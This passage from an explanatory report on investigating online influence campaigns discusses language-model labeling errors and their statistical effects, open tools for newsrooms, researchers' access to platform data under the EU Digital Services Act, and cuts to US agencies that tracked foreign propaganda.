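The difference reverses in the last row, which could easily happen if the ordinary users write about the war more ambiguously than the campaign does.

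Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors matter. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. Careful prompt writing hardly reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion, which ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue, as investigators of propaganda often need to do.

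They also found that 100 human labels protected against false discoveries better than 100,000 labels from a model, because more labels reduce random error but not bias. If 30% of posts contain a claim, an estimate from 100 human labels has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the researcher knows it is rough. With 100,000 machine labels the standard error is about 0.14 points, so an estimate that is off by two points because of the model's bias still looks extremely precise. However, 100 human labels alone will miss small but real differences.

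Labeling errors especially distort counts of rare categories. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language networks posting in Japanese-language X, reports that political claims made up only 0.038% of the networks' posts, and that a human check found its category labels imprecise. If a model mislabeled one commercial post in a thousand as political, it would produce more than twice as many false political labels as the total number of political posts reported. The study's broader conclusion, that the activity was crude and mostly commercial, is safer than the exact percentage.

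Labeling errors can also be deliberate. Baumann and colleagues found that someone who tried different models and a few rewordings of the prompt could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses where no real effect existed. A government accused of running a campaign could therefore reasonably ask how investigators chose their prompt, or commission a study that clears its name. Investigators can protect themselves by announcing the model and prompt before they see the results. An open model makes this more convincing because critics can rerun the same model with other prompts.

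### Tools outside the big institutions

The CopyCop network impersonated the French newspaper Ouest-France. Staff at the paper's parent group, SIPA Ouest-France, then worked with Icard and colleagues at French research institutes and Airbus, using open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to label topics and find leaked instructions. Vistak and colleagues built on VoxCheck's catalog and published their code and data, so a Ukrainian newsroom could in principle keep the system running. Groups with limited hardware can still tune a model, and *Hidden Persuasion* (2025), on manipulation techniques in Ukrainian and Russian Telegram posts, recommends Google's open Gemma models for this.

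Bluesky lets anyone run a moderation service that labels posts, and users choose which services to follow. A civil society group could use an open model to label suspected campaign posts there without asking Bluesky's permission. Chou and colleagues suggest that open models could support this kind of moderation on users' own devices.

Most of these systems are research code, however, and a newsroom would need a programmer to install and maintain them. Some of the best-known independent trackers don't depend on models. The volunteers of @antibot4navalny helped expose Doppelganger by following its accounts by hand. Tian and colleagues argue that such campaigns are now far too large for manual work, but even if a model sorted the accounts, the volunteers would still have to decide which ones to accuse.

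Free tools can also fail when they lose their source of data. Italian researchers built CooRnet to find accounts that shared the same links at nearly the same time. It needed no language model, but it got its Facebook data from CrowdTangle, a Meta service, until Meta closed it.

### Investigators inside the companies

Investigators at AI companies and platforms can use the strongest closed models, but their main advantage is the records they can search. A small open model could have linked published Iranian articles to text ChatGPT had generated, but outsiders didn't have ChatGPT's logs.

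The study of Japanese-language X allows a rough comparison between outside investigators and a platform's own staff. The researchers identified 734,173 coordinated accounts, and by the time they checked, X had suspended 96.79% of them. X may have found them using device and payment records, or because they were crude spam. A large count by outsiders may therefore consist mostly of accounts that a platform would have removed anyway. The study can't show how many accounts both sides missed.

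Company investigators have limits too, since each company sees only its own service and can stop publishing at any time. Access for outside investigators is therefore important even when they have weaker tools.

### What data outsiders can get

Twitter gave academic researchers free access to its archive until 2023, when it began charging them. That year, its $5,000-a-month plan allowed a customer to collect one million posts a month, or half a cent per post. At that price, the six million X posts that Cinus and colleagues collected before the 2024 US election would have cost $30,000. The Telegram collection was free, but the same number of posts from X would have cost about $6,800. That is more than the $5,800 for labeling the collection with GPT-5.5, and about 20 times the cost of labeling it with the cheap model.

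CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as comments, but researchers have to apply and work inside a controlled system. Most commercial newsrooms aren't eligible.

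These changes have influenced which platforms researchers study. Chou and colleagues chose Bluesky because Twitter had restricted access, and found about 1.6 billion posts from some 25 million accounts there. Telegram's public channels are similarly open. Investigators therefore know more about platforms that share data than about the bigger ones, regardless of which platforms the campaigns prefer. Synthetic campaigns like TeleTwin's are partly a way to work around this lack of data.

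The European Union has tried to solve the problem by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at nonprofit organizations, can ask platforms for data that is already public. Those affiliated with a research organization can also apply for internal data. A national regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a formal request. Applications for internal data opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

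Platforms have resisted giving researchers access even to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request this data. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 could eventually give outsiders the device and account records that would distinguish paid impostors from sincere activists. It doesn't yet seem to have replaced Twitter's old archive, which researchers were still using in 2026. The law covers only research into risks within the EU, so a study of the Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic would probably not qualify. Applications take time, so this route is better suited to studying a campaign afterward than to exposing it before an election.

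### Institutions cut and created

The United States has closed or reduced much of its official capacity to track foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend its mandate. In April 2025, the department closed the smaller office that had replaced it. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and that August the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The Trump administration argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. Platforms and researchers lost government contacts who could sometimes tell them, from classified sources, who was behind a network.

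The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped organize the 2021 workshop on language models and propaganda, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Stanford disputed that it was dismantling the center. Renée DiResta, the observatory's former research manager, still publishes on influence operations, and researchers at Clemson University and DFRLab were investigating Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026.

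European governments have mostly built up such teams instead. France created VIGINUM in 2021. In June 2024, Germany's interior ministry opened a central office for detecting foreign information manipulation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to connect national efforts. These bodies focus on Europe, so they don't fully replace American teams that also watched Africa, Latin America and Asia.

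### Models, data or staff

What investigators lack depends on where they work and which platform they study. Vistak and colleagues, who studied Telegram, had free data and a model that worked fairly well, but too few people. Academics who study X or Facebook more often lack data. Investigators who work for a platform have the data and the models, so what they find depends on how many people their employer assigns to the work.

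A lack of good models now seems to be the smallest problem for outside investigators. On simple sorting tasks, a laptop model performs almost as well as a leading service. Better models would help with harder judgments, but Liu and colleagues got most of their performance from when accounts posted, and Luceri and colleagues' best version used only hashtags, links and mentions. Both results suggest that another kind of data is usually more useful than a better text model.

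Poor data also creates more work for staff. In the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 campaign accounts among a million, the method flagged 10,790 accounts. If each takes ten minutes to check, one person would need about 1,800 hours, or 45 working weeks. If device records cut the false alarms to a tenth, the list would shrink to about 1,800 accounts and the checking time to 300 hours. A language model could shorten the list too, but someone would still have to check the model's errors before publicly accusing anyone.

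Some of the work still needs people who follow the channels closely enough to recognize a new storyline. VoxCheck compiled its catalog in 2022 and 2023, and by the time Vistak and colleagues labeled their sample, the annotators found 20 storylines that weren't in it and had to be added. A model told to choose from the old list would have missed them or put them in the wrong category.
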